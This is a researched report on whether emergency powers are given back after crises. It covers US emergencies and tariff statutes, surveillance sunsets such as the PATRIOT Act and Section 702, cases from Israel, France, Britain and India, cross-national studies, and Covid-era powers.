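The border-wall emergency of 2019 is a harder case for Kavanaugh's side, because Congress had already used its control over spending. It had refused to give Trump all the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so in February he declared an emergency in order to use military construction funds instead. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him got 248 votes, 38 short of two-thirds of those voting. Both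 houses passed a second resolution in September. He vetoed that as well, and the Senate fell seven votes short of overriding him. Trump kept the emergency in place until he left office.

Dreeben and colleagues also list laws that took powers back and passed with enough votes to override a veto. Their best example is the National Emergencies Act itself. But President Ford's Republicans had won only 144 House seats in 1974, two fewer than they needed to sustain a veto on their own, and few presidents have so little support in Congress. The other main example is the repeal in late 2025 of the authorisations for the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq. It was part of the annual defence bill, which passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and which Trump signed. The first authorisation had been in force for 34 years, and it is hard to see what he lost by giving it up. Congress can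 apparently take back powers that presidents no longer much want. That is useful, because a later president might have used them, but it doesn't help Congress stop a president who is using a power now.

### What the 91 emergencies are

Going by the status column of the Brennan Center's table, 47 emergencies were still in force in June 2026. Presidents had revoked 32, five had lapsed because no one renewed them, and Congress had ended one. The other six are unclear because the table shows neither a renewal nor a revocation for them, and at least one only modified an earlier order.

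Half of the 47 emergencies had lasted more than about 11 years, and 12 had lasted at least 20. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. These emergencies are still in effect, so their final durations will be longer. The ones that presidents revoked lasted a median of about four and a half years, ranging from less than two months to nearly 25 years. Some of these were revoked only because a new declaration on the same subject had replaced them.

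The Brennan Center marks only seven of the 91 emergencies as not involving IEEPA. Most of the rest are sanctions programmes, which block the property of people connected with situations such as the war in Congo or repression in Belarus. A president must declare an emergency before freezing property under IEEPA, so presidents declare one each time they start a new programme. Many of these situations are serious, but few are emergencies for the United States in the ordinary sense.

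This weakens the count as evidence for the retrieval problem. Congress hasn't failed to take back a power if it was content for the president to keep using it. Presidents have also ended many emergencies once the reason for them had gone. The first President Bush lifted the Nicaraguan and Panamanian emergencies in 1990 and the South African one in 1991. So a good deal of rollback happens, but the person who holds the power decides when.

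Revoking an emergency also leaves the underlying statutes in place. Without a vote in Congress, Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump declared a new one on his first day back in 2025.

Old emergencies matter because a president can attach new measures to them. In March 2025, Trump expanded the 2015 Venezuelan emergency to support tariffs on countries that imported Venezuelan oil. He also used the 2021 Russian emergency and a 1995 Iranian one for tariffs. An emergency can also outlast its original purpose. In 2014 Obama cancelled the substantive provisions of a 2003 order protecting Iraqi assets but left the emergency in place, and presidents have renewed it ever since.

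The yearly renewal requirement has not been much of an obstacle to continuing an emergency. One of the Iranian emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come early and the next one came late. The government renewed it anyway, and it is still in force.

### The tariff emergencies

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA for tariffs, a use that was much less popular in Congress. In February he invoked emergency powers over illegal drugs and imposed duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese ones. In April he declared an emergency over the trade deficit and added a duty of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% within days.

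The Senate voted 51 to 48 that April to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but the House did not take up the resolution. A Senate vote on the worldwide tariffs failed in a 49 to 49 tie. In October the Senate passed three more resolutions, against the tariffs on Brazil (52 to 48), Canada (50 to 46) and the world (51 to 47). The worldwide resolution passed the Senate that time, although Dreeben and colleagues write that it failed for lack of Republican votes.

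The National Emergencies Act sets deadlines meant to force a vote, but Republican leaders in the House blocked one by getting the chamber to adopt rules under which the days did not count. The Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in November that he would have stepped in if he thought the president had overstepped on tariffs. Robbins (2025), writing in *Speaker Johnson Proves the Necessity of Reviving the Nondelegation Doctrine* for a group that campaigns against broad delegation, takes this as a sign that Congress can't be trusted to guard its own powers. When the House finally voted on the Canadian emergency in February 2026, it voted 219 to 211 to end it.

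None of these votes came near two-thirds. But Trump had not needed to veto the resolutions, because his allies in the House had kept them from reaching him. The arithmetic of the retrieval problem doesn't account for party control. A president usually leads one of the two parties, and when that party controls a chamber, a majority that wants a power back may not get to vote on it.

The courts ended the tariffs instead. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, six of the Supreme Court's nine justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets a president "regulate" imports, and they concluded that this does not include a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts added that, on the government's reading, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices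 in the majority relied on an ordinary reading of the text, so a majority of the Court did not endorse his point about how hard it is for Congress to take power back.

The ruling ended the tariffs but left the emergency in place. Trump ordered an end to the IEEPA tariffs the same day, but on 24 March he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year. Similarly, Nixon's 10% surcharge on imports in 1971 lasted less than five months, but the emergency he declared with it was still in force two years later. The renewal matters because IEEPA expressly allows a president to prohibit imports during an emergency, and the Supreme Court declined to define the limits of a president's other powers over imports.

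On the day of the ruling, Trump also turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, the time-limited power in Diedrich's table. It allows a surcharge of up to 15% on imports for up to 150 days, and only Congress can extend it. The new 10% duty took effect on 24 February, the same minute customs officers stopped collecting the IEEPA tariffs, according to the law firm White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff*. A week before the deadline, Fortune (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to extend the duty, with midterm elections approaching and voters unhappy about prices.

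The surcharge expired on 24 July under its statutory time limit, without a vote in Congress and before the courts had resolved the case against it. The Court of International Trade had ruled against the surcharge, but the appeal was still pending at the end of August, according to Strix's *The Section 122 Surcharge Ended July 24, 2026* (2026), a customs broker's guide.

Importers noticed less of a change. As the surcharge was about to expire, Trump announced new tariffs on 60 countries under Section 301 of the same Act (Datoc, 2026, *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*). WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026) reported double-digit rates, so many were at least as high as the 10% they replaced. Section 301 has no 150-day limit, and *Beyond the Surcharge*, by the consultancy BRG, describes it as one of the more durable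 powers the administration was moving to.

Section 301 restrains a president more than IEEPA seemed to. The US Trade Representative must first investigate, consult the country concerned and publish findings, so a president can't change the rates overnight as Trump did with China in April 2025. The president also had this power before the crisis. But the 150-day limit ended only the power it applied to, and Trump could keep much of the policy under another existing statute.

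## Which emergency laws outlived their emergencies, and which were repealed?

Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and Britain and France turned temporary terrorism powers into permanent law. But Britain also scrapped its wartime identity cards, and India amended its constitution after the Emergency of 1975–77 to make emergencies harder to declare. Because these five cases were chosen for their outcomes, they can't show how often governments give emergency powers back, though they can suggest why some powers ended and others didn't. Surprisingly, the powers that survived in these cases were the ones that legislators had to renew regularly.

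### Israel's yearly vote

Israel's provisional legislature declared a state of emergency in May 1948, during the first Arab-Israeli war. Since the 1990s the Knesset, Israel's parliament, has had to renew it at least once a year. While it is in force, the cabinet can issue regulations that override the Knesset's laws (The Times of Israel, *Knesset votes to extend state of emergency for another year*). According to Johnson, the regulations expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them.

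The Knesset's yearly vote to renew Israel's state of emergency has become a formality. In December 2024, 29 members voted to renew, seven voted against and two abstained, according to JNS's *Israel's state of emergency extended for a year*. The other 82 members stayed away. A newly elected Knesset extended the emergency again in November 2026, according to JNS's *Knesset votes to extend longstanding state of emergency* (2026).

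Israel keeps renewing its state of emergency partly because it has fought many wars since 1948, and partly because many of its laws apply only during an emergency, including a 1979 law on detention without trial and a 1957 law that lets ministers control the supply of goods and services. If the Knesset let the emergency lapse, these laws would stop applying, so a legislator who thinks the emergency is absurd may still vote to renew it. In 1999, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to end the emergency. The court dismissed the petition in 2012, partly because the government had started to rewrite the laws that depend on the emergency. If the government ever finishes that work, Israel could end the emergency and still keep many of the powers.

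A newer power has already outlived its emergency. In April 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Knesset let ministers ban foreign broadcasters they considered a threat to security. The target was Al Jazeera, and the power was tied to a separate emergency that dated from the start of the war. The Knesset ended that emergency on 1 December 2025. Later that month it voted 22 to 10 to keep the power until the end of 2027, whether or not there is an emergency, according to The Times of Israel's *Knesset extends authorities' power to ban broadcasts deemed harmful to security* (2025).

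### How temporary terrorism laws became permanent

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, using a law passed in 1955, during the Algerian War. The state of emergency was supposed to last 12 days, but Parliament kept extending it, and it lasted almost two years. Police used their emergency powers to search more than 4,000 homes without a judge's warrant. Johnson cites an analysis which found that courts reviewed nearly half of the emergency measures under a weaker test than the strict one they were supposed to apply.

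The law that took over in 2017 was milder in some respects. Police needed a judge's approval to search a home, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Parliament also set the main powers to expire in December 2020, but it later extended them to July 2021 and that month made them permanent.

Britain took much longer to reach the same result. In November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act eight days later. It let police hold terrorism suspects for 48 hours, and for up to five more days if the home secretary agreed, without bringing them before a judge. The home secretary could also ban people from Great Britain, including British citizens from Northern Ireland. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the Act, called the powers draconian, and they were set to expire after six months unless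 Parliament renewed them.

Parliament renewed the powers in the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 for a quarter of a century, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Roy Jenkins, who had introduced it as Home Secretary, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that it would still be law nearly two decades later. Labour voted against renewal for years in opposition. But in government, two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, it passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which was permanent and covered terrorism of every kind.

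The regular votes did have some effect. Ministers commissioned reviews of the Act, and the power to ban people from Great Britain lapsed in 1998. A court ruling also improved the detention power, though slowly. In 1988, in *Brogan v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had kept suspects too long without bringing them before a judge. The government responded by opting out of that part of the human rights convention, and withdrew the opt-out only when the 2000 Act let judges approve longer detention. Parliament raised the limit from seven days to 14 in 2003 and to 28 in 2006. The increase to 28 days needed yearly renewal, and a new government let it lapse in 2011. The limit is now 14 days again, twice what it was in 1974, but police need a judge's approval to hold anyone that long.

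Johnson blames permanent emergencies on constitutions that give detailed rules for starting an emergency but few for ending it. This explanation doesn't fit Israel, France and Britain very well, because all three required legislators to vote again, and the legislators kept voting yes.

### The end of British identity cards

Parliament passed the National Registration Act in September 1939, at the start of the Second World War. Everyone had to register and carry an identity card, and police could demand to see it. The government wanted the register for conscription and rationing. Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* notes that it also needed up-to-date population figures, because the last census was from 1931. Health Minister Walter Elliot expected registration to take about three weeks.

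The Act had no expiry date and would stay in force until the government declared the emergency over by Order in Council, a formal executive order. Clement Attlee's Labour government chose not to do so after the war, and by 1950 the police had standing orders to ask everyone they stopped for a card.

In December 1950, Harry Willcock refused to show his identity card to a policeman who had stopped him for speeding in north London. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no penalty, and he appealed, arguing that the emergency was over. Egan's *Harry Willcock* (1997) recounts that the attorney general answered that Parliament had legislated in 1939 for several undefined emergencies, so the end of one didn't end the Act. A court of seven judges dismissed the appeal in June 1951 because no Order in Council had ended the Act. But the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, complained that using wartime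 laws in this way turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers, and he urged other magistrates to impose no penalty in similar cases.

Willcock lost, but within a week London's police had orders to ask for a card only when "absolutely necessary", such as when they suspected a serious crime or desertion, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1951 vol 489 cc193-4W* (1951), the official record of Parliament. The government still wouldn't give up the law. Attlee told the Commons that he already kept the remaining emergency laws under review (Hansard's *HC Deb 02 July 1951 vol 489 cc1894-5*, 1951), and two days later a minister told the Lords that the government could not abolish the cards at once.

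The Conservatives won the election that October, promising to free people from wartime controls. In February 1952 they announced the end of the cards, although the police and the security services wanted to keep them. Food rationing, one of the original reasons for the register, lasted another two years. The National Health Service kept using the registration numbers for its patients, but the duty to carry a card and the power to demand one ended. Nearly all the authority the scheme had given the state over people was therefore withdrawn, almost seven years after the end of the war.

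Britain's Second World War limits on buying foreign currency lasted far longer. The Attlee government put them into an ordinary statute in 1947, and no government lifted them until 1979.

### India changes the rules for the next emergency

In June 1975 an Indian court voided Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament. Less than two weeks later, on her advice, the president declared an emergency, citing "internal disturbance". The government censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 people without trial. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled four to one that detainees couldn't ask a court to release them while the emergency lasted. Parliament amended the constitution to limit the courts' powers and extended its own term from five years to six.

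No institution forced Gandhi to end the emergency. In January 1977 she called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost badly to a coalition led by people she had imprisoned. Her government revoked the emergency before leaving office.

The new government then repealed the main detention law and reversed many of the constitutional changes. The most important reform, the Forty-fourth Amendment of 1978, replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" and barred any government from suspending the right to life and personal liberty, even in an emergency. Before the amendment, a simple majority in each house could approve an emergency, which then continued until the government revoked it. Now both houses must approve an emergency within a month and again every six months, each time by two-thirds of those voting, but a simple majority of the lower house can end it.

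Continuing an emergency in India takes more votes than ending one. If all 543 members of today's lower house vote, 362 must approve an extension, while 272 can end the emergency at any time. This means 182 members can stop an emergency by voting against its renewal.

The rollback was incomplete. Part of the amendment would have tightened the rules on detention without trial, but no government has brought that part into force. Gandhi returned to power in January 1980, and that year Parliament passed a new law that allows detention without trial for up to a year. The limits on declaring an emergency have lasted, though, and India fought Pakistan in 1999 without declaring one.

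### The PATRIOT Act's end dates

The USA PATRIOT Act provides the clearest evidence on sunset clauses, which end a law or power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2004 Congress added a seventeenth with the same deadline. The whole list is known, so the evidence doesn't depend on selected examples of provisions that expired or survived.

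| Provision | Original end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 surveillance provisions | End of 2005 | Made permanent in March 2006 |
| Section 215, on obtaining records | End of 2005 | Lapsed briefly in June 2015, narrowed, expired in March 2020 |
| Section 206, on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone | End of 2005 | Lapsed briefly in June 2015, expired in March 2020 |
| The "lone wolf" provision, on foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group | End of 2005 | Lapsed briefly in June 2015, expired in March 2020 |
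| Most of the rest of the Act, including searches that the target learns of only later | None | Remained in force |

Fourteen of the 17 provisions became permanent at the first big deadline, and the other three lasted another 14 years. That is a poor record for sunset clauses, though some of the 14 dealt with fairly routine matters, such as warrants for stored voicemail.

Section 215's deadline had little effect until the public learned how the government was using the law. The section let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain any "tangible things" relevant to an investigation of terrorism or espionage. From 2006 the court accepted the government's view that this covered the records of nearly every phone call in the country. The public didn't know, and Congress extended the section several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security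 Agency, revealed the programme. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that Section 215 had never authorised it.

The next deadline came less than a month later. Opponents in the Senate blocked a plain extension, so the section lapsed on 1 June. Congress restored it a day later, but in a law that ended the bulk collection of phone records. The agency's narrower replacement cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation before the agency shut it down in 2019.

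In March 2020 the three provisions expired again. The two houses passed different versions of a renewal, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House dropped the bill. Trump's vetoes had kept the border-wall emergency in force the year before, but vetoing the renewal of a power that has an end date helps that power expire.

The government may still use the expired provisions in investigations that were already open on the expiration date. The FBI also kept an older, narrower power to get business records, and it can demand some records through national security letters without a judge's approval.

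### Section 702: the law ended and the surveillance continued

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act began as an emergency measure too. After the 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without the court orders the law required. The press exposed this in 2005, and in 2008 Congress passed Section 702 to authorize this kind of surveillance. It let the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

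The programme also picks up messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant. Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time after a fight over those searches. The 2024 renewal came with 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026). The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. CyberScoop found that supporters and critics disagreed about what such numbers showed. The drop is consistent with the FBI using the power less while its legal basis stayed the same.

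Section 702 surveillance authority was due to end on 20 April 2026. House Republican leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal and then the 18-month one Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the deadline by ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). On 30 April it passed a second short extension, which cleared the House by 261 to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). A third attempt failed in June, amid a separate dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies (DiMolfetta, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, 2026). Section 702 expired for the first time on 12 June.

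Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and that each approval stays valid for its full term even if Section 702 has expired. The court last approved the programme on 17 March 2026, so according to the Brennan Center, collection can continue until March 2027, nine months after the lapse. Companies have little chance of refusing successfully. Yahoo tried in 2008, after an earlier version of the law had expired, and the court ordered it to comply. A company that refuses now risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public (2026).

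If Congress does nothing before March, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do that for 350,000 people, so this would be a real rollback. But supporters of the programme are looking for ways around the deadline. The Congressional Research Service reports that two Republican committee chairs asked the administration in June to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. In November, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to put a renewal into the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably demand reforms, takes its seats. More than 25 civil liberties groups objected. The matter was still unresolved on 18 November.

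Congress has restrained the executive through bills that a president has to sign, but such bills can also preserve a power that couldn't win a vote on its own.

### Why did some powers end?

Requiring a new vote seems to matter less than how many people must agree to renew the power. British and French governments usually control a majority in the chamber that decides, so they can get a renewal passed if they want it. In the United States, a renewal needs both houses and usually the president, and any of them can let the power lapse. India's amendment has a similar effect, since few governments hold two-thirds of the seats in both houses. A sunset clause in a parliamentary system may lead to little more than an annual debate. Legislators also often demand an end date for the measures that worry them most and that governments most want to keep, so the powers that came up for renewal may have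 been harder to end anyway.

Elections ended the powers in both successful cases, Britain in 1951 and India in 1977, where the winners had campaigned against the controls. A change of government wasn't enough by itself. Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017 and put the emergency powers into ordinary law that autumn. British Labour did much the same in 2000.

This difference is probably due in part to who bore the burden. Nearly every adult in Britain had to carry an identity card. Indians who had never been near a prison lived with censorship and a campaign that sterilised more than 8 million people in a year, many of them under pressure. The British terrorism powers fell mainly on Irish people, and the French ones on Muslims, so most voters could support them without being affected themselves. Secret surveillance is an extreme case because people can't object to what they don't know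 about. Section 215 faced little opposition until Snowden revealed how the government was using it.

Courts rarely ended a power outright. They refused to in Britain in 1951, India in 1976 and Israel in 2012. But a judgment can still change what officials do, as Goddard's criticism of identity cards did. The American ruling on phone records came just before a deadline, when opponents in Congress could use it.

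Emergency powers were hardest to take back once they had moved into ordinary law. After France put its emergency measures into its security code and removed the end date, they no longer depended on a declared emergency or a renewal vote. The same was true of the 14 permanent PATRIOT Act provisions. Opponents of such a power have to win a majority for repeal, perhaps long after the crisis that made people notice it. Britain did lift its currency controls, but only 32 years after the 1947 Act.

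## What do comparisons across many countries show?

Democracies decline more often during a state of emergency than at other times, according to research covering dozens of countries, but many countries recover quickly afterwards. This research doesn't rely on hand-picked cases. However, it mostly measures democracy scores, civil liberties or deaths, and doesn't track whether governments gave up the particular powers they had taken, so it is only indirect evidence about the ratchet effect.

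### Do emergencies damage democracy?

Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. This increase is relative. If 2% of democracies began to decline in an ordinary year, 3.5% would do so in a year under emergency, so the great majority of emergency years would still pass without a decline.

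The size of the effect is uncertain. A year earlier, Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) had put it at 59%, using the same number of countries over the same period. They explained that version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Using data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts, they counted 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. They also reported that when a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy collapsed 86% of the time. We can't infer much about emergencies from that figure without knowing how often democracies collapse after a serious decline without one.

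A war or an attempted coup can damage a democracy whether or not anyone declares an emergency, so it is hard to separate the effect of the emergency from that of the crisis. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for other influences on democracy, such as economic development and inequality. This guards against the possibility that poor and unequal countries have both more emergencies and weaker democracies. But development and inequality barely change in the weeks when a coup attempt pushes a government into declaring an emergency, so adjusting for them can't remove the effect of the coup attempt. An economic crisis can also weaken a democracy by itself. According to *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil when the economy is also in crisis.

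Leaders who are already dismantling a democracy also have good reason to declare emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy to 2010, ten years before its parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree. Lührmann and Rooney seem to recognise this problem, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of a sick democracy but can also make it worse. They have shown that emergencies and democratic decline are correlated, but probably not how much of the decline emergencies cause.

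The type of crisis seems to matter a good deal. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* found that in established democracies from 1973 to 2018, democracy declined after emergencies over domestic, man-made crises but not after those over natural disasters. This suggests that declaring an emergency is not enough by itself to damage a democracy. Man-made crises may do the damage themselves, or they may give leaders a better excuse for measures such as arresting the opposition, which would be hard to justify after a flood.

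Comparing governments that have suffered the same kind of shock is more informative. Bjørnskov and Voigt (*When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, 2020) studied terrorist attacks in 79 countries and found more repression after a government had declared an emergency. This is better evidence that emergency declarations themselves do some harm, although the governments that made them may have been more inclined to crack down anyway.

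### Natural disasters

Governments can't cause an earthquake to gain power, so natural disasters offer a cleaner test. Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, counting only those that affected at least one person in a thousand. They scored each country's constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency, based on who can declare it, who must consent and what grounds are allowed. They separately scored the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press.

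In simplified form, they estimated

ln(killed) = α + β × ln(affected) + γ × (powers gained) + other factors,

where ln is the natural logarithm and the other factors include national income, population and the form of government. If γ is positive, then among disasters that affect equally many people, more die in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency powers.

Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in disasters where governments had stronger emergency powers, the opposite of what those powers are supposed to achieve. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of this result. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear overall effect on deaths, but human rights suffered more where declaring one was easier, especially in severe disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that many governments use their emergency powers for purposes other than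 disaster relief.

But the results were much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If using emergency powers caused deaths, we would expect more deaths when a declaration had made those powers available. Bjørnskov and Voigt could estimate the effect of a declaration only imprecisely, so they may have missed a difference. Countries don't get their constitutions at random, though, so a permissive one may also be a sign of something else that makes disasters deadlier, such as unaccountable officials. Bjørnskov and Voigt found no sign that disaster-prone countries write more permissive constitutions, which rules out one alternative explanation but not this one.

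Even if the effect is real, it concerns what governments do during a disaster. A government could misuse its powers during a flood and give them all back a month later.

### Can a country recover and still keep the powers?

For the same reason, democratic decline during an emergency is a poor measure of the ratchet. Democracy fell much further in India's emergency of 1975–77 than in France's of 2015–17, yet India gave back more of its emergency powers than France did.

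V-Dem's policy brief *Pandemic Backsliding* cites Lührmann and Rooney for the claim that leaders often abuse emergencies, by taking excessive measures or by keeping emergency provisions after the situation improves. Leaders may well do both, but the 75% figure concerns decline while an emergency is in force, so it can't show that they keep the provisions afterward. Lührmann and Rooney do give a reason to expect the provisions to last. Even if the opposition defeats a leader who has abused an emergency, the new leaders have less incentive to restore the old rules while they are still trying to secure their own control. India's new government still restored many of the old rules after 1977.

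Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, come closest to measuring what happens after an emergency. They examined how long civil liberties and the quality of institutions took to return to their earlier levels after 850 emergencies around the world. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, but others took a very long time, and some may never have recovered. These results are evidence against the strong version of the ratchet thesis, that every emergency does lasting damage, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that some do.

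Recovery took longer in countries whose constitutions give the executive more power during an emergency. One explanation is that leaders with more power to lose hold on to it for longer. Another is that a government with more power can do more damage to rights, and a larger fall takes longer to reverse. If rights scores recover by 5 points a year, a country whose score fell by 10 points needs two years to recover and one whose score fell by 20 needs four, even if both governments are equally willing to give up their powers.

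Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* also analyses how long increases in repression and declines in the rule of law and GDP last after an emergency. These figures describe an emergency's after-effects, and the declaration itself can last much longer or shorter. Many American sanctions emergencies, for example, have lasted over a decade with little effect on ordinary Americans' civil liberties.

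The baseline problem applies here too. If a country's rights record was already getting worse before the emergency, its score may never return to its old level, for reasons unrelated to the emergency.

### Emergencies that broke the law

Governments sometimes keep emergency powers by ignoring the legal limit on how long an emergency can last. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, coded 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or about 13%, to be unconstitutional. They counted an emergency as unconstitutional if the government broke the rules for declaring it, exceeded its powers during it, or failed to end it after the longest period the constitution allows. Only the last of these is a failure to give powers back, so at most 115 of the emergencies could have failed in this way, and the real number is probably much lower.

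The low number is less reassuring than it looks, because an emergency can last indefinitely without breaking any law, as Israel's has. The count would also exclude a government that ended its emergency on time after copying the powers into ordinary law.

Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their constitutions, though *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic. Unlawful emergencies were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Stricter rules can produce more violations even if governments behave the same, because a government that declares an emergency alone breaks the law only if the constitution requires another body's approval. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that second chambers make governments behave worse.

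### Emergency powers in international organisations

International organisations also take on new authority in crises, and it tends to become permanent. *International authority and the emergency problematique* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examined the UN Security Council after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the World Health Organization (WHO) during the SARS epidemic, and the European institutions that oversaw bailouts in the euro crisis. It found that in each case the organisation's exceptional powers had become permanent or were becoming so.

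The WHO is the clearest case. Under rules from 1969, it could publicise an outbreak only with the affected country's approval. When SARS spread in 2003, its officials publicly criticised China and advised travellers to avoid ten areas, including parts of China and Canada. They had no legal mandate to do this and didn't ask those countries' permission. But most governments considered the response a success, and in 2005 the member states adopted new rules that let the WHO's director-general declare an international health emergency and recommend measures. The director-general used these powers in the influenza pandemic of 2009 and the Zika outbreak of 2016.

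This authority outlasted its crisis, but it is a fairly benign example. The member states had already spent years negotiating new rules without success, so SARS may have brought forward a change that would have come anyway. They also approved the new powers after the epidemic had ended, although some did so grudgingly. And the WHO gained the power to make recommendations, which governments can ignore.

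The Security Council met more resistance. Less than three weeks after the 2001 attacks, it ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, although it had previously dealt only with particular conflicts and threats. When it prepared a similar resolution on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, a sizeable group of countries, including Brazil, India and Pakistan, objected that it had no authority to make general laws. They won a few changes to the wording, but the Council passed the resolution, and it passed similar ones in 2014 and 2017. The five permanent members gained most from the new power, and each can veto any attempt to take it back. No majority can override that veto, so the power is even harder to take back than in Washington.

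Kreuder-Sonnen gives no example of a successful rollback, but describes the ratchet as a tendency that a strong enough coalition might overcome. We can't infer how common the mechanism is from three cases picked to show that it exists. Greece may be a partial counterexample. Its lenders had demanded a say over economic legislation as a condition of its 2015 bailout, and Kreuder-Sonnen lists this among the powers that persisted. But the bailout programme ended in August 2018, and after that the lenders could no longer withhold an instalment over a bill they disliked.

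### Data that would measure rollback directly

To measure rollback, researchers would need to track individual powers as well as countries. France's emergency would need at least two entries in the data, because the power to search homes without a judge's approval lapsed but a milder version of the power to confine suspects became permanent. A single score for French democracy would not show this difference.

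For each power, researchers would need to record who held it before the emergency, when the executive gained it, when it lapsed, and whether an ordinary law replaced it. Bjørnskov and Voigt's index covers only what constitutions allow, so it leaves out powers that rest on ordinary statutes, such as the British terrorism laws and the PATRIOT Act. Researchers would also need to follow similar countries that had no emergency, to estimate which powers governments would have acquired anyway.

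Estimates of how long emergencies usually last can be badly misleading if they leave out those that haven't ended. Suppose that three emergencies end after one, two and three years, and two others are still running after 40. Counting only the three that ended gives an average of two years. Researchers would have to keep the unfinished cases in the data and estimate the chance that an emergency ends in each year, given that it has lasted until then.

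The hardest information to get would be how often officials use each power and who really makes the decisions. Laws and expiry dates are usually public, but records of use often aren't. Before Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, a researcher could have followed every vote to renew Section 215 of the Patriot Act without learning what the government was using it for.

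## Were the powers taken during the Covid-19 pandemic given back?

Governments gave back most of the powers that affected daily life. By 2023 lockdowns, curfews and forced business closures had ended almost everywhere, and legislatures in several American states had cut their governors' emergency powers below the pre-pandemic level. Hungary was the main exception in Europe. Its government kept ruling by decree until May 2026, and some of its decrees are now ordinary law.

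The pandemic tests the ratchet thesis better than most crises because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few weeks and took similar measures against it. By April 2020, 41 of the 74 countries that legal scholars were following had declared a state of emergency or used emergency powers, and the others relied mainly on ordinary health laws. If one country kept its powers and another didn't, the type of crisis can't explain the difference. But no country escaped the pandemic, so there is no control group to show what governments would have done without it.

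### Lockdowns and emergency declarations

Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in four days in March 2020. The Act had a two-year limit, and most of its remaining temporary powers expired on schedule in March 2022. The government mostly didn't try to renew these powers, but a few provisions on courts, inquests and sick pay lasted up to six months longer. Parliament also permanently allowed remote court hearings.

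England's lockdowns rested on a public health law from 1984, not on the Coronavirus Act, and that law is still in force. In April 2020 lawyers disagreed about whether it let ministers confine the whole population, and that December the Court of Appeal decided that it did. Ministers lifted the last domestic restrictions in February 2022, but a future health secretary has clearer authority to order a lockdown than anyone had in 2019.

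France did more to dismantle its legal powers. Parliament created the legal regime for a "state of health emergency" in March 2020 and let it expire at the end of July 2022, a year after making counterterrorism powers permanent.

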